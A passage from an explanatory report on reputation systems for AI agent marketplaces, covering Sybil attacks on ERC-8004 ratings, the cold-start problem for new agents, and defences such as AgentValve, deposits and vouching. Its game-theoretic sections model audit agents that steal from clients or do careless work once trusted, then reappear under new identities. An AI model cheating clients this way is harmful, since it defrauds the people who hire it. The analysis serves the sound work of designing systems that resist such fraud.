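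NostrAgent tries to discourage this with a price of 1,000 satoshis per identity, so the thirty accounts would cost 30,000 satoshis, or 0.0003 bitcoin. Larsen and Moghaddam call the design a deterrent and don't claim formal resistance to Sybil identities. In their tests, five fake identities reached a trust value of 0.48 for 5,000 satoshis, and a ring of twenty reached 0.998.

### Which scores can resist Sybil identities

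In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) examined which formulas can resist this kind of attack in principle. They treat a reputation system as a function that takes the network of who trusts whom and gives each account a score. The function is symmetric if the scores depend only on the network's shape, so that renaming the accounts doesn't change them. A plain average of all ratings and EigenTrust with equal starting shares are both symmetric.

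No useful symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil identities. In the proof, an attacker opens one new account for every existing account and copies every rating among them. The copied network has the same shape as the original, so a symmetric function must give the copy of the top-ranked account the same score as the original, which leaves the attacker with an account tied for first place. At Base's median fee of $0.0027 per record, copying all 122,798 feedback records would cost about $330, not including account setup.

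A system can avoid this result only by treating some accounts differently for reasons unrelated to the network's shape. For example, the purchasing agent might know a client personally, or trust a company that has checked reviewers' identities. Cheng and Friedman showed that formulas that follow trust from a chosen starting point can resist Sybil identities under certain conditions. One such formula, maximum flow, treats each trust link as a pipe with a fixed capacity and calculates how much trust could flow from the starting point to the agent under review. New accounts on the attacker's side can't increase the flow through the pipes that lead there.

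Maximum flow protects agents' scores from manipulation better than it protects their ranks. If a competitor's score depends partly on trust that flows through the audit agent, the audit agent can withdraw its endorsement and move ahead of the competitor. Scoring agents by their single strongest path prevents this, as long as paths never get stronger as they get longer, because a competitor whose strongest path runs through the audit agent can't rank above it. But this rule ignores all other paths, so five independent clients who vouch for an agent may count no more than the one with the strongest path.

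*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies the flow idea to payments between agents. Each link has a capacity in money, and a client can pay an unfamiliar agent only if the links between them have enough free capacity. A payment reserves that capacity. Good or neutral feedback from the client releases it, while bad feedback uses it up permanently. If only two links run from honest agents to the security company's accounts, and each has a capacity of $10, honest agents can have at most $20 at risk, no matter how many accounts the company opens or how highly those accounts rate one another. Zhang and colleagues tested the design with up to 10,000 artificial Sybil identities, and losses stayed within the limit.

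The limit caps the purchasing agent's loss at $20 but doesn't estimate how likely the audit agent is to find the flaws. The limit also rises with the capacity that honest agents extend, so a company could do good work on small jobs, win more capacity from its clients, and then cheat on a larger job.

### Can the registry be repaired?

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to ERC-8004, but they didn't build or test any of them.

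One proposed fix is to replace the plain average with a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest ratings. A single rating of −155,000 would then have almost no effect. But an attacker who writes more than half the ratings controls the median, and flagged reviewers wrote over 90% of the feedback on BSC and Base. The researchers also want to limit how much each reviewer can contribute, since one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. If that limit applies to addresses, an attacker can post one rating from each of 1,181 accounts.

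No method of averaging ratings helps if they measure different things. Of the 764 scores above 100 on Base, 730 were revenue figures. On Ethereum, the tag "review" covered both a five-point and a hundred-point scale, so a 4 could be excellent or terrible. Xiong and colleagues therefore propose a public list that fixes the unit and range for each tag.

The recommended limits per principal address the main weakness. They would group reviewers by funding or verified identity, cap what each group can contribute, and extend the ban on self-review to every account in the owner's funding group. TrustAgent describes a similar rule in its own scoring, which gives each group one vote. The security company would then need thirty separate funding sources to cast thirty votes, which takes more effort than creating thirty keys. If the test wrongly groups unrelated customers of one exchange, a cap does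 less harm than removing them, because they still share one vote. However, attackers would adapt once money depended on the test, and the May figures cover reviewers who had little reason to hide their funding.

Requiring proof of interaction would stop reviewers from rating agents they have never used. The contract would have to confirm that the rated agent received the payment before the review was posted, because a payment reference alone doesn't show who received the money. That check would currently reject nearly all the real payments in the data. The 668 transfers on Base went to a shared escrow contract, which later paid the agents at addresses that didn't match their registrations. Marketplaces would first have to publish which agent each payment was for. Even then, a company could pay its own agent and get most of the money back. CryptoSlate adds that treating payment as a sign of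 credibility will make big spenders look trustworthy. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the registry start by showing how many of an agent's reviews are backed by evidence.

Finally, a system could make a score more expensive to influence when more money depends on it. A reviewer might put down a deposit and lose it if a dispute shows that the review was false, or a review's weight might depend on how much the reviewer paid. Somebody has to establish fault before a reviewer loses a deposit, and this is as hard for a review of an audit as for the audit itself.

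Weighting by payment is simpler but easier to cheat, because a company that pays its own agent loses only the marketplace's commission. If the commission is 5%, the security company could match $10,000 of honest payments to a competitor for $500. A deposit or fee large enough to deter the company would also deter honest clients, who usually gain nothing from writing a review.

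## Why discounting self-reports holds back new agents

A purchasing agent that gives self-reports little weight, treats accounts with a common funder as one and asks for proof of payment is hard to fool. But these precautions worsen the cold start problem, in which a new agent can't win clients without a record or build a record without clients.

### How long the loop takes

Suppose the software firm requires a Beta score of 0.9 for payment code, and a new audit agent never makes a mistake. After eight independently attested successes, its score is (1 + 8) / (2 + 8), or 0.9. If self-reports counted at a weight of 0.1 without limit, 80 claims would have the same effect, and the agent could write them in a minute. If their total weight were capped at one observation, the claims alone could not raise its score above 0.67, and the agent would still need seven clients to report successes.

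If the newcomer wins 2% of the requests it answers, eight jobs take about 400 requests. Stricter clients make the wait much longer.

| Required score | Faultless jobs needed | Self-reports needed at weight 0.1, with no cap | Requests needed at a 2% win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 80 | 400 |
| 0.95 | 18 | 180 | 900 |
| 0.99 | 98 | 980 | 4,900 |

If an established agent wins and completes 80 of 400 requested jobs while a newcomer completes eight, the gap between their records grows even if they do equally good work.

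The estimate of 400 requests is optimistic. It assumes that every client leaves a report, and if only half do, the newcomer needs 800 requests. It also assumes no failures, and a single failure raises the number of successes needed from 8 to 17. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has only a 66% chance of completing eight jobs without a failure, so about a third of these agents would need 18 jobs or more. Finally, the 2% has to come from clients with lower standards, since a client that insists on 0.9 never hires the newcomer. Those clients may offer a different kind of work, which does little to help the newcomer qualify with stricter clients if the system keeps a separate record for each type of task.

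Old evidence may also fade faster than new evidence arrives. Suppose the newcomer answers ten requests a day and so wins a job every five days. If evidence loses half its weight every three days, as in Cairn, the newcomer never has more than about 1.5 jobs' worth of evidence. Its Beta score then peaks at 0.71, however long it works without a mistake.

### Who bears the risk of the first job

A newcomer can try to break the loop by charging less. Suppose a client's code contains one serious flaw. An established agent has a 0.8 probability of finding it, and the client estimates the newcomer's probability at 0.5. If missing the flaw would cost the client $2,000, choosing the newcomer adds $600 to the client's expected losses. The newcomer can offset that by cutting its fee from $800 to $200. But if missing the flaw would cost $10,000, the added expected loss is $3,000, and the newcomer would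 have to do the audit for free and also pay the client $2,200.

A client deciding whether to try a newcomer doesn't count the benefit to later clients, who would learn from the trial how good the newcomer is without bearing the first client's risk. Pallais (2014) made this argument about human workers in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*. Hiring an inexperienced worker produces information about the worker's ability, and if that information is public, the worker gets the benefit. Firms will therefore hire too few inexperienced workers unless the workers can compensate them for the risk.

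Pallais tested the idea with a field experiment in an online marketplace. She hired 952 randomly chosen workers and gave them either detailed or coarse public evaluations. Being hired substantially improved workers' later employment, and so did getting the more detailed evaluation.

The random choice matters because employers normally pick the applicants who look best, and those workers might have done better later anyway. Workers who received either kind of evaluation had done a job for the same employer, so the advantage of a detailed evaluation came from what later employers could read about the work. A reputation system that stores only a star rating may therefore hold back good newcomers even after somebody hires them.

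The results may not carry over fully to software agents. A person can learn from a first job, but most agents run the same software before and after it, so any part of the effect that came from learning would disappear. A principal can also replace an agent's model the day after a good evaluation, while a worker remains the same person. But a company can run thousands of copies of a good agent at once, which makes a single informative trial more valuable than it would be for a person.

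The biggest difference is how easily one party can apply many times. If a marketplace gave first jobs to randomly chosen new agents, a company could register a thousand identities and collect most of the jobs. It could also do careless work under each identity and then abandon that identity.

### Why newcomers have to pay dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much cooperation a community can sustain when its members can change names for free. In their model, players meet in random pairs each period, and each either cooperates or defects. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each period, a share *α* of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers joins. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but nobody can tell a true newcomer from a player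 who has just changed names.

If names are permanent, the players can all cooperate, welcoming newcomers and defecting only against someone who misbehaved in the previous period. This arrangement fails when players can change names freely, because a player can defect, gain 1, take a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer. Players then cannot treat newcomers well without also rewarding those who have just shed a bad record.

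Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets a veteran in good standing, the newcomer cooperates, but the veteran sometimes defects. Veterans need to defect just often enough to make changing names unprofitable.

Suppose 10% of players leave in each period. A player who cheats gains 1 immediately and has a 90% chance of remaining for the next period, when it returns as a newcomer. If veterans are collecting dues in that period, the cheater loses 2 by meeting a veteran, because it gets −1 instead of 1. If it meets another newcomer, it loses 1, because as a veteran it could have collected dues itself. The chance of meeting a veteran is 90%, so the average loss is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. If veterans collect dues with probability *q*, the expected loss equals the gain from cheating when 0.9 × *q* × 1.9 = 1, so *q* has to be about 0.58.

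In a large population with few mistakes, the general formula is *q* = 1 / ((1 − *α*)(2 − *α*)), and the average payoff per period is 1 − *α* / (2 − *α*), compared with 1 under full cooperation.

| Players replaced each period | Average stay | How often veterans collect dues | Average payoff per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 periods | 51% | 0.995 |
| 10% | 10 periods | 58% | 0.947 |
| 20% | 5 periods | 69% | 0.889 |

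The community loses little when members stay for a long time, but newcomers bear the whole loss at once. With 10% turnover, a newcomer can expect a payoff of about −0.05 in its first period, compared with 1.06 for a veteran.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. The result depends on those mistakes. If nobody made mistakes, the players could welcome newcomers and threaten to stop cooperating for good after a single defection. With even a small error rate, someone in a large population defects by mistake almost immediately, and cooperation ends. A few malicious players would have the same effect.

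The proof also shows that dues waste the least when they benefit somebody else, as when a new seller accepts a lower price or a new card trader sends the first card. Friedman and Resnick consider it less efficient to restrict newcomers to low-stakes dealings, because then nobody receives what the newcomers lose. By this standard, a threshold of 0.9 is an especially wasteful form of dues, because an audit agent that sits idle for 400 requests benefits only its competitors, whereas one that works at a discount saves its client money.

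The model probably understates the problem for new agents, because random matching guarantees every newcomer a partner. A newcomer in the model can start earning trust immediately, whereas a new audit agent may never get the chance. The model also assumes that the public history is accurate, with no false reviews, and that each player uses only one name at a time. Finally, it assumes that players misbehave by choice or by accident, never because they lack skill. This limits how well it applies to auditing, since dues can deter a capable agent from cheating but can't make a weak auditor better.

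#### Fees and permanent names

An entry fee could replace the dues, but it is hard to set when some players are much richer than others. Friedman and Resnick give an example with 10% turnover in which a unit of money matters a hundred times as much to poor players as to wealthy ones. To deter a wealthy player from cheating and paying again, the fee would have to be at least 111 units. A poor player expects to gain only about 10 units over its whole time in the game, so it wouldn't join. A registration fee for agents has the same problem if it must deter a well-funded company without excluding a lone developer.

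Friedman and Resnick prefer identifiers that a person can obtain only once per community. An intermediary checks who is applying and signs the new identifier without seeing it, so members stay anonymous but can't start over under a new one. In their model, this restores full cooperation, apart from mistakes. With agents, the intermediary would have to limit each principal to one identity, and a principal could get around that limit by setting up new companies.

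### When it pays to burn a reputation

In that model, every player gains the same amount by cheating, regardless of record. In a real market, a trusted agent handles larger jobs and so can steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) presents a theoretical model that accounts for this difference. It treats reputation as capital with two parts, each measured from 0 to 1. The *level* is how well clients have rated the agent, and the *maturity* is how much evidence supports those ratings.

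Level and maturity together determine how much business clients entrust to the agent, and the higher one is, the more an increase in the other adds. In the version that Gatta and colleagues simulated, the volume of business is the square root of level times maturity. An agent with a level of 0.9 handles 90% of the maximum volume if its maturity is also 0.9, but only 9% if its maturity is 0.01. A newcomer with perfect early reviews is like the second case because its level is high but its maturity is low.

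In each period, the agent can work honestly and earn a fee *f* on each unit of volume, or steal a share *θ* of the volume. If it steals, it pays a re-entry cost and starts again with a poor reputation. It values the next period's income at *β* times today's, and *β* is closer to 1 when clients arrive more often.

If reputations change very slowly and the agent has no deposit at stake, an agent that stays honest forever earns fees worth *f* / (1 − *β*) per unit of volume. When *θ*, the amount it can steal per unit, is larger than that, a better reputation makes cheating *more* attractive. Gatta and colleagues use *f* = 0.06 and *θ* = 0.7 as their baseline. With *β* = 0.9, the fees are worth 0.6 per unit, less than the 0.7 the agent can steal. Under the model's formula, with the baseline re-entry cost of 0.05, the agent then behaves honestly while it is small and cheats once its volume passes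 about 45% of the maximum. With *β* = 0.95, the fees are worth 1.2 per unit, so a better reputation makes the agent safer to deal with.

#### What generosity to newcomers does

In this model, how clients treat newcomers determines how much business an agent gets after it cheats and starts again. The next table shows the formula's results with *β* = 0.95 for different volumes of business given to a new identity. All volumes are shares of the maximum.

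| Volume given to a new identity | Agents that gain by cheating if re-entry costs 0.05 | Agents that gain by cheating if re-entry is free |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | Those with less than 27% |
| 5% | Those with less than 1.4% | All |
| 10% | Those with less than 66% | All |
| 20% | All | All |

At a starting volume of 1%, an agent that has to pay to come back never gains by cheating. At 20%, every agent gains by cheating, even the most trusted, because it can steal from its first clients under each new name and still make a profit. A re-entry cost lets clients give new identities a higher starting volume before cheating becomes profitable.

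However, the formula overstates the case for suspicion. It assumes that reputations barely move, which removes a new agent's best reason to be honest in practice, the prospect of growing. When Gatta and colleagues solved the full model numerically, the formula was accurate for very slow updates and less accurate as reputations changed faster. A marketplace therefore shouldn't use the exact percentages to set its rules.

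#### Keeping, replacing or selling an identity

An agent that cheats may be better off keeping its name. If it has 100 good reports, one bad report lowers its Beta score only from 0.99 to 0.98, while a new identity would start at 0.5. Gatta and colleagues proved that, if the value of future business is held fixed, cheating is at least as attractive when the agent can keep what remains of a good reputation as when it has to start from nothing. In their simulations, the result generally held when that value could adjust. A system that averages a proven theft into a long record therefore gives established agents a protection that newcomers don't have.

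The owner of an ERC-8004 identity can also sell it. If clients don't notice the sale and continue to trust the identity, the same comparison suggests who would pay the most. With *β* = 0.95, an honest buyer could earn fees worth up to 1.2 per unit of volume, more than a thief could steal, so the honest buyer would outbid the thief. With *β* = 0.9, the thief would normally outbid the honest buyer.

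Friedman and Resnick mention two models by the economist Tadelis in which selling names has different effects. In one, skilled players sell their names to less skilled ones, which makes a good name less informative but not worthless. In the other, the hope of selling their names keeps players honest until they leave. A new agent could buy an old identity to get a track record, but bad newcomers can do this as well as good ones.

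#### Less reason to do good work

A short record can also affect the quality of a newcomer's work. Gatta and colleagues found that, for an agent that never cheats, the best level of effort rises, or at least doesn't fall, as its record matures. A better rating brings in little extra business when hardly any evidence supports it, so a newcomer has less to gain from working harder on each job. If clients ignore newcomers' early results, newcomers may do worse work, and clients will then conclude they were right to ignore those results.

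Requiring a deposit doesn't solve this. In the same analysis, a larger deposit never increases effort and can reduce it, because tying up money makes additional business less profitable.

### Unknown agents and bad agents

Both models justify some suspicion of new identities, but neither justifies treating an unrated agent like one with a proven bad record. An unrated agent has the same Beta score as one that succeeded in 50 of 100 jobs, but there is a 10% chance that its true success rate is above 0.9, and almost no chance that the other agent's is.

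The right starting score depends on how many new identities belong to agents that have returned under a new name. Suppose genuine newcomers succeed in 70% of jobs and returning agents succeed in 20%. If one new identity in ten belongs to a returning agent, a new identity has an expected success rate of 65%. If half do, the rate falls to 45%. A starting score of zero would be correct only if every new agent always failed. A marketplace could estimate the rate by following a sample of new identities, and should expect it to be lower when identities are easy to create.

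QuickNode's *Reputation formula (v1.3)*, used on its public explorer for ERC-8004 agents, gives each agent a composite score from 0 to 100 and a separate confidence tier. As of 30 April 2026, an agent with no feedback and no completed validation received a score of 0 and low confidence. Versions before 1.1 gave such agents 35 or 41 because two components of the score defaulted to 100 when there were no data. QuickNode removed that default on the principle that agents must earn their reputation.

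The confidence tier is meant to keep users from misreading the composite score. It is low for agents with fewer than five interactions, and QuickNode tells users to ignore the score in that case. A purchasing agent that follows this advice will treat a new agent as unknown, but one that only sorts agents by score will put the new agent last.

It even ranks the new agent below agents with terrible records. On networks without a validation registry, client ratings make up about 59% of the score. About 24% depends on how many different clients left feedback, and about 18% on how little of it they withdrew. An agent gets the maximum score on the last two components if every rating comes from a different client and nobody withdraws one, even if all the ratings are zero. Applying the formula to four simple records gives these results.

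| Agent's record | Composite score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | Low |
| One rating of 0 | 41 | Low |
| Fifty ratings of 0 from fifty clients | 41 | High |
| Five ratings of 100 from five accounts | 100 | Medium |

A rule that accepts any agent with a score above 40 would therefore admit an agent that failed fifty clients and reject one that has never had a client.

The last row shows how a dishonest newcomer can avoid this treatment. The tier counts interactions without checking whether the clients are separate parties, so a principal could post the five ratings from its own accounts. At the median fee Xiong and colleagues found on Base, this would cost about 1.4 cents. An honest newcomer that waits for real clients would still have a score of zero.

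Leaving the score blank for agents without evidence would avoid these problems, as long as the software reading it doesn't treat the blank as a zero. A blank score also suits agents that lose all their feedback when a system filters out suspected Sybil identities, because losing unreliable praise doesn't show that an agent does bad work.

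## How new agents can earn independent evidence

*Anduin* (2026) rates providers from records of who has paid whom. It leaves a newly listed provider unrated until at least one "co-user", a buyer linked to the client through shared providers, adopts it. Being unrated is fairer to a new agent than a score of zero, but the agent still needs a first buyer. Payment records can help other buyers learn of a good first job, but the agent has to find that job some other way.

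Chishti and colleagues suggest starting new agents with larger deposits, sandboxed tasks or demonstration tasks, and leave the right balance to later experiments. A newcomer might also have an established party vouch for it, inherit a reputation, receive work set aside for untried agents, or prove facts that don't depend on a track record. A reputation system can use any of these methods and still give self-reports little weight.

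| Route | Who pays at first | What evidence results |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration task or benchmark | The newcomer, or a marketplace that funds tests | A tester's score on problems with known answers |
| Sandboxed or low-value jobs | The client, who supervises, and the newcomer, who earns little | Clients' reports on small jobs |
| Deposit | The newcomer | A record of promises kept, where somebody can check them |
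| Vouching with shared losses | The voucher, if the newcomer fails | The voucher's own estimate of the risk |
| Inherited reputation | The operator or toolmaker, whose name suffers if the newcomer fails | The records of related agents or tools |
| Reserved work | The clients who get untried agents, or a marketplace that compensates them | Reports on ordinary jobs |
| Proof of a current fact | The newcomer | A checked fact about the operator |

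### Demonstration tasks and benchmark credentials

Demonstration tasks suit security auditing well because a tester can hide ten flaws in a program and count how many the agent finds. An ordinary client can't tell a careful audit from a careless one. The result is available the same day, and no client is relying on the audit.

In *AgentDID*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how an issuer could turn such a test into a signed credential. The issuer confirms who controls the agent, then sends the agent a new prompt and checks the answer for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the model. The issuer also calls each tool the agent claims to have and runs a benchmark suited to the agent's field. The example credential records a score of 0.785 on AgentBench, a general test of agents, with the benchmark's version and a link to the full report. The score averages results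 on household planning, web shopping, operating-system tasks and lateral thinking. None of these involves finding security flaws, so the purchasing agent would need a different benchmark.

An old credential may describe software that the operator has since replaced. AgentDID therefore adds a short probe just before a job. In AgentDID's example, the agent must summarise a new text, fetch today's date and compute the text's hash before a deadline. A correct answer shows that something at the agent's address can do these tasks now. The agent could still forward the probe to a better agent, or calculate the hash without the tool it claims to use.

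A developer can tune an agent to a public benchmark, so Chishti and colleagues recommend tests that generate new tasks each time. The security company can also enter the same agent many times under different names. Suppose the agent finds each planted flaw with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and the pass mark is nine flaws out of ten. One attempt has a 15% chance of passing, but ten attempts have an 80% chance of producing at least one pass. With 40 planted flaws and a pass mark of 36, that 80% falls to about 2.5%. Longer tests are a better defence than a higher pass mark, though they cost more to run.

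Xu and colleagues tested AgentDID on an Ethereum test network, where issuing and checking credentials took seconds and blockchain fees stayed below a dollar. They assumed issuers were honest and didn't measure whether agents with better credentials do better work.

### Small jobs and graduated authority

Low-value jobs give a new agent real work while limiting the damage it can do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls the general approach "graduated authority". Agents that have earned little trust work under mandatory oversight and caps on transaction value, while those with strong reputations work with little intervention.

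The system's permission rules give new agents a way to start working. For routine tasks that a client can easily reverse, an agent may get standing access because it belongs to a known organisation or holds a current safety certificate, even if it has no record. For dangerous tasks, it gets access only to what the task needs and only while the task lasts, with human approval where appropriate. If an agent's reputation suddenly falls, the system cancels the agent's active permissions, including any the agent has passed on to other agents.

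Giving the new audit agent a read-only copy of an internal tool and no network connection wouldn't protect the software firm from a missed flaw. To avoid relying on the newcomer, the firm could give it code that an established agent has also audited. Suppose the established agent found eight flaws, and the newcomer finds seven of those plus two that the established agent missed. Catching seven of the eight suggests that the newcomer finds about 88% of flaws. This estimate assumes that the two agents miss different flaws. If both run on the same model, they may overlook the same ones and look better than they are.

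This evidence costs the client extra, because it buys a second audit or pays a person to check the newcomer's report. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can also improve its record by accepting only easy jobs. They suggest replacing a single score with signed credentials for particular skills, and judging how an agent works, including how clearly it explains its reasoning. Their proposal includes no experiments and doesn't specify how quickly a newcomer's cap should rise.

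### How AgentValve limits payments to unknown agents

AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, does contain such a rule. Clients can pay only through links with free capacity, and a new agent has no incoming links, so it has to buy one from a *TrustRoot*, an account that the designers assume to be honest. If the new audit agent starts with $10, the process works like this.

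1. The audit agent pays a $10 fee that it can never recover. In return, the contract creates a $10 link from the TrustRoot to the agent, provided the TrustRoot's budget for newcomers has that much left. Nobody has to approve the agent individually.
2. A new client pays the agent $10 for a small job. The money goes straight to the agent, and the payment reserves the link's capacity.
3. A good rating from the client releases the capacity and, unlike a neutral one, adds a direct $10 link from the client to the agent. A bad rating destroys the capacity.
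4. If the client gives no rating before the deadline, the contract treats the silence as neutral.

As long as the client gives only good ratings, its direct link equals the total it has paid the agent. The limit can therefore double with each payment, from $10 to $20 and then to $40. After eight payments, each as large as the rules allow, the limit would reach $1,280, enough for an $800 audit. An agent that wanted the audit job immediately would need an $800 link, which costs $800.

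#### The guarantee

Divide all agents into an honest group *H* and a dishonest group *A*. AgentValve guarantees that at any moment

exposure of *H* ≤ total capacity of the links from *H* to *A*

Exposure here means payments to dishonest agents for which no rating has been given yet, plus any further payments the contract could accept at that moment. The guarantee holds because every route from an honest client to a dishonest agent crosses at least one link between the groups, and two payments can't reserve the same capacity at once.

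New identities can raise the limit only by buying links. Thirty identities that each buy a $10 link pay $300 in total and raise the limit by $300, the same as one identity that buys a $300 link. A simple form of graduated authority might instead cap each newcomer separately at $10, which would let a thousand free identities take $10,000.

AgentValve limits losses at any one moment, but not over time. Suppose the dishonest group can receive $20, and its clients don't notice the bad work until after the deadline. The contract then releases the capacity, and the group can take another $20. After ten rounds it has taken $200 without exceeding the limit. The proof assumes that honest clients rate the work in time, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that clients may not recognise a failure by then. This is a serious weakness for security audits, where a missed flaw may stay hidden for months.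 A longer deadline would help, but would tie up capacity that honest agents need.

The limit also covers only the payment. If a newcomer charges $200 for an audit and misses a flaw that costs the client $10,000, the guarantee doesn't cover the $10,000 loss. Graduated authority addresses this kind of harm more directly, because the client can restrict the newcomer to unimportant code or have a person check the result. A client could combine the two approaches, using AgentValve to limit the money at risk while also restricting the newcomer's access.

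#### False bad ratings

Malicious buyers can also attack honest agents by hiring them and rating them badly. AgentValve limits how much capacity honest agents can lose among themselves this way. If a route may have at most *h* links, the loss is at most *h* − 1 times what the malicious buyers have paid honest agents. With routes of up to six links, $100 of payments could destroy up to $500 of capacity. The calculation ignores refunds, so the attack may cost less than $100.

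A newcomer is especially vulnerable to bad ratings from rivals because it may have only one link. A rival could register a new buyer, pay the audit agent $10 and rate it badly. The audit agent would keep the $10 but lose its link, which also cost $10, and would have to buy another before it could find its next client.

#### Test results

Zhang and colleagues tested up to 10,000 fake identities while keeping the dishonest group's incoming links fixed, so the guarantee already implied that the group's limit wouldn't change. The test mainly confirms that the software applies the rule correctly. Under two comparison rules, which set payment limits by the amount of good feedback, 10,000 identities could receive 10,000 times as much as one.

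The tests of ordinary payments better show the downsides of this protection. Each figure below is the share of 100 payment requests for which the software found a route, in either a network derived from Ethereum transactions or an artificial one.

| Longest route allowed | Ethereum-derived network, 1,055 accounts | Artificial network, 8,192 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 links, 1 path | 13% | 0% |
| 6 links, up to 4 paths | 41% | 85% |
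| 10 links, up to 8 paths | 50% | 100% |

The payments in the first network were at most 0.00494 ether, or about $12 at the paper's exchange rate, but half of them still failed under the most generous setting, and 44% would have failed whatever the route limits. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the current market and expect the problem to shrink as it grows. The artificial network supports that expectation, but they gave every account in it six outgoing links, while accounts in the Ethereum data average about 1.5.

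Admitting a payment over a single link cost about $0.04 to $0.21. The tests ran on a local copy of the blockchain software, and nobody has yet shown how real newcomers and clients would behave under these rules.

### Deposits

A deposit gives the client something to collect if the newcomer breaks a promise. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for promises that software can check against a log. The audit agent's operator might promise that the agent will send the client's code only to addresses on an agreed list. The operator puts money in a contract and sets the payout for a violation.

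During the job, logging software records the agent's tool calls and sends the client signed fingerprints of the log. A client who suspects a violation files a claim and puts up a bond. The operator then has three days to give the log to an independent verifier, which compares it with the fingerprints and applies the rule. If the agent broke the promise, or the log is missing or altered, the client receives the payout. Otherwise the operator keeps the client's bond.

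On three benchmarks, the system detected 63.6% of runs that contained violations. This rose to 79.8% when the researchers changed the agents' software to record permissions and other security information in a structured form. The false-positive rates were 6.7% and 7.4%. The researchers also ran 16 claims on Base's main network to check that the payment process worked.

False positives matter a lot when violations are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 jobs contain a violation, and clients file a claim whenever the rule indicates one. With the original software, about 32 payouts would be correct and 64 wrong. A well-funded company could absorb those losses, but a newcomer might lose its whole deposit without breaking a promise.

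Hua and colleagues also assume that the operator installs the logging software correctly and that the agent can't bypass it. That may be reasonable for an established company, but it is a lot to assume about an unknown one. The system covers only objective violations, so it could enforce "the agent will not send the code elsewhere" but not "the agent will find every serious flaw". A long record of jobs without claims also isn't good evidence by itself, because a company can hire its own agent and never file a claim.

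#### How large a deposit has to be

Gatta and colleagues show why the size of a deposit should depend on the operator's cost of locking up money. In their baseline, with a 6% fee and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent without a deposit cheats once it handles more than about 45% of the maximum volume. Their formula also gives the smallest deposit that prevents cheating at every volume.

| Cost of locking up money, per period | Deposit needed, as a share of business | Share of the fee that the deposit uses up |
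|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.9% | 4% |
| 5% | 11.0% | 9% |

The operator with more expensive capital earns less from honest work, so it has less to lose by cheating and needs a larger deposit. It also pays more for each dollar it locks up. A lone developer who borrows at a high rate therefore faces more than twice the burden of a company with cheap credit. In the model, the system always catches cheating and takes the deposit. A market that misses some violations would need larger deposits.

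Gatta and colleagues recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating, because a larger one can reduce the quality of honest work. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) combines a minimum entry deposit with probation, so that the protocol can penalize providers without raising the entry deposit. A provider that fails a check loses money, can't work until it restores the deposit, and may move to a probation tier with different pay.

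### Vouching with shared losses

An established audit company could vouch for the newcomer and agree to pay half the client's loss if the newcomer fails. Suppose a missed flaw would cost the client $2,000. If the company thinks there is a 10% chance of failure, it expects to pay $100. At 40%, it expects to pay $400. It would therefore charge more to vouch for a newcomer it considers riskier, so the client can learn more from its fee than from free praise.

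The guarantee has some value even if the vouching agent and the newcomer secretly share a principal. The recommendation then deserves no weight, but the client can still collect the money. To deter deliberate fraud, the guaranteed amount must exceed what the newcomer can steal. If a company controls both agents, takes an $800 advance payment and forfeits a $400 guarantee, it still gains $400.

The client must also check that the voucher hasn't pledged the same money to others. A $1,000 deposit behind fifty newcomers covers only one $1,000 loss. AgentValve prevents double counting by reserving capacity for each payment. In AgentValve, a bad rating also imposes a mild shared loss by destroying capacity along the whole route, including other agents' links. Those agents lose some of their ability to route payments but no money.

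*AgentCity* (2026) proposes rules for economies of agents, in which agents contribute to a pool that shares the risk of forfeited deposits. The pool makes a single failure easier for a newcomer to survive, but it gives each member less reason to investigate the others because all contributors share the cost. A voucher who pays for its own mistaken recommendation has a stronger reason to be careful. Nobody has tested both arrangements with agents, so the difference in how well they screen newcomers is still a prediction.

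### Reputation inherited from operators, models and tools

The security company may already run several audit agents with good records. A client could reasonably expect the company's next agent to be better than a random newcomer, but how much better depends on how similar its agents are to one another.

Suppose the earlier agents in a new agent's family succeed in 80% of jobs on average. If their success rates vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.16, the Beta model gives the family record about as much weight as five jobs. If the rates are very similar, with a standard deviation of 0.09, the weight rises to about twenty jobs. This weight affects how long a new agent with no failures takes to reach a score of 0.9.

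| Starting evidence | Starting score | Faultless jobs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 8 |
| Family record, weight of 5 jobs | 0.80 | 5 |
| Family record, weight of 20 jobs | 0.80 | 20 |

A strong family record helps a new agent win its first job, but it can slow down an agent that is much better than its relatives, because that agent has to overcome their failures as well as its own lack of history.

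Operators can exploit inheritance if new agents benefit from the operator's good record but their failures don't count against it. An operator could launch a hundred careless agents under a respected name and retire each one after its first complaint. Counting part of every failure against the operator's record would remove much of the gain. Clients also have to confirm that an agent belongs to the operator it names, since any agent can claim to belong to a well-known company.

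Sharing a model with a successful agent is weaker evidence than sharing an operator and a design, because two audit agents may use the same model with different instructions, tools and time limits. AgentDID's watermark test could help an issuer check the model, but the client would still have to judge how much of an agent's success came from the model.

*A two-layer model for attributing reputation across agent compositions*, a forum proposal, would let agents, including new ones, inherit some of the reputation of the tools they use. An agent that claims to use Slither, a tool for finding flaws in smart contracts, would have to buy a financial position in Slither's reputation. The system would record that position with the agent's work, then credit or debit the tool once the quality of the work was known.

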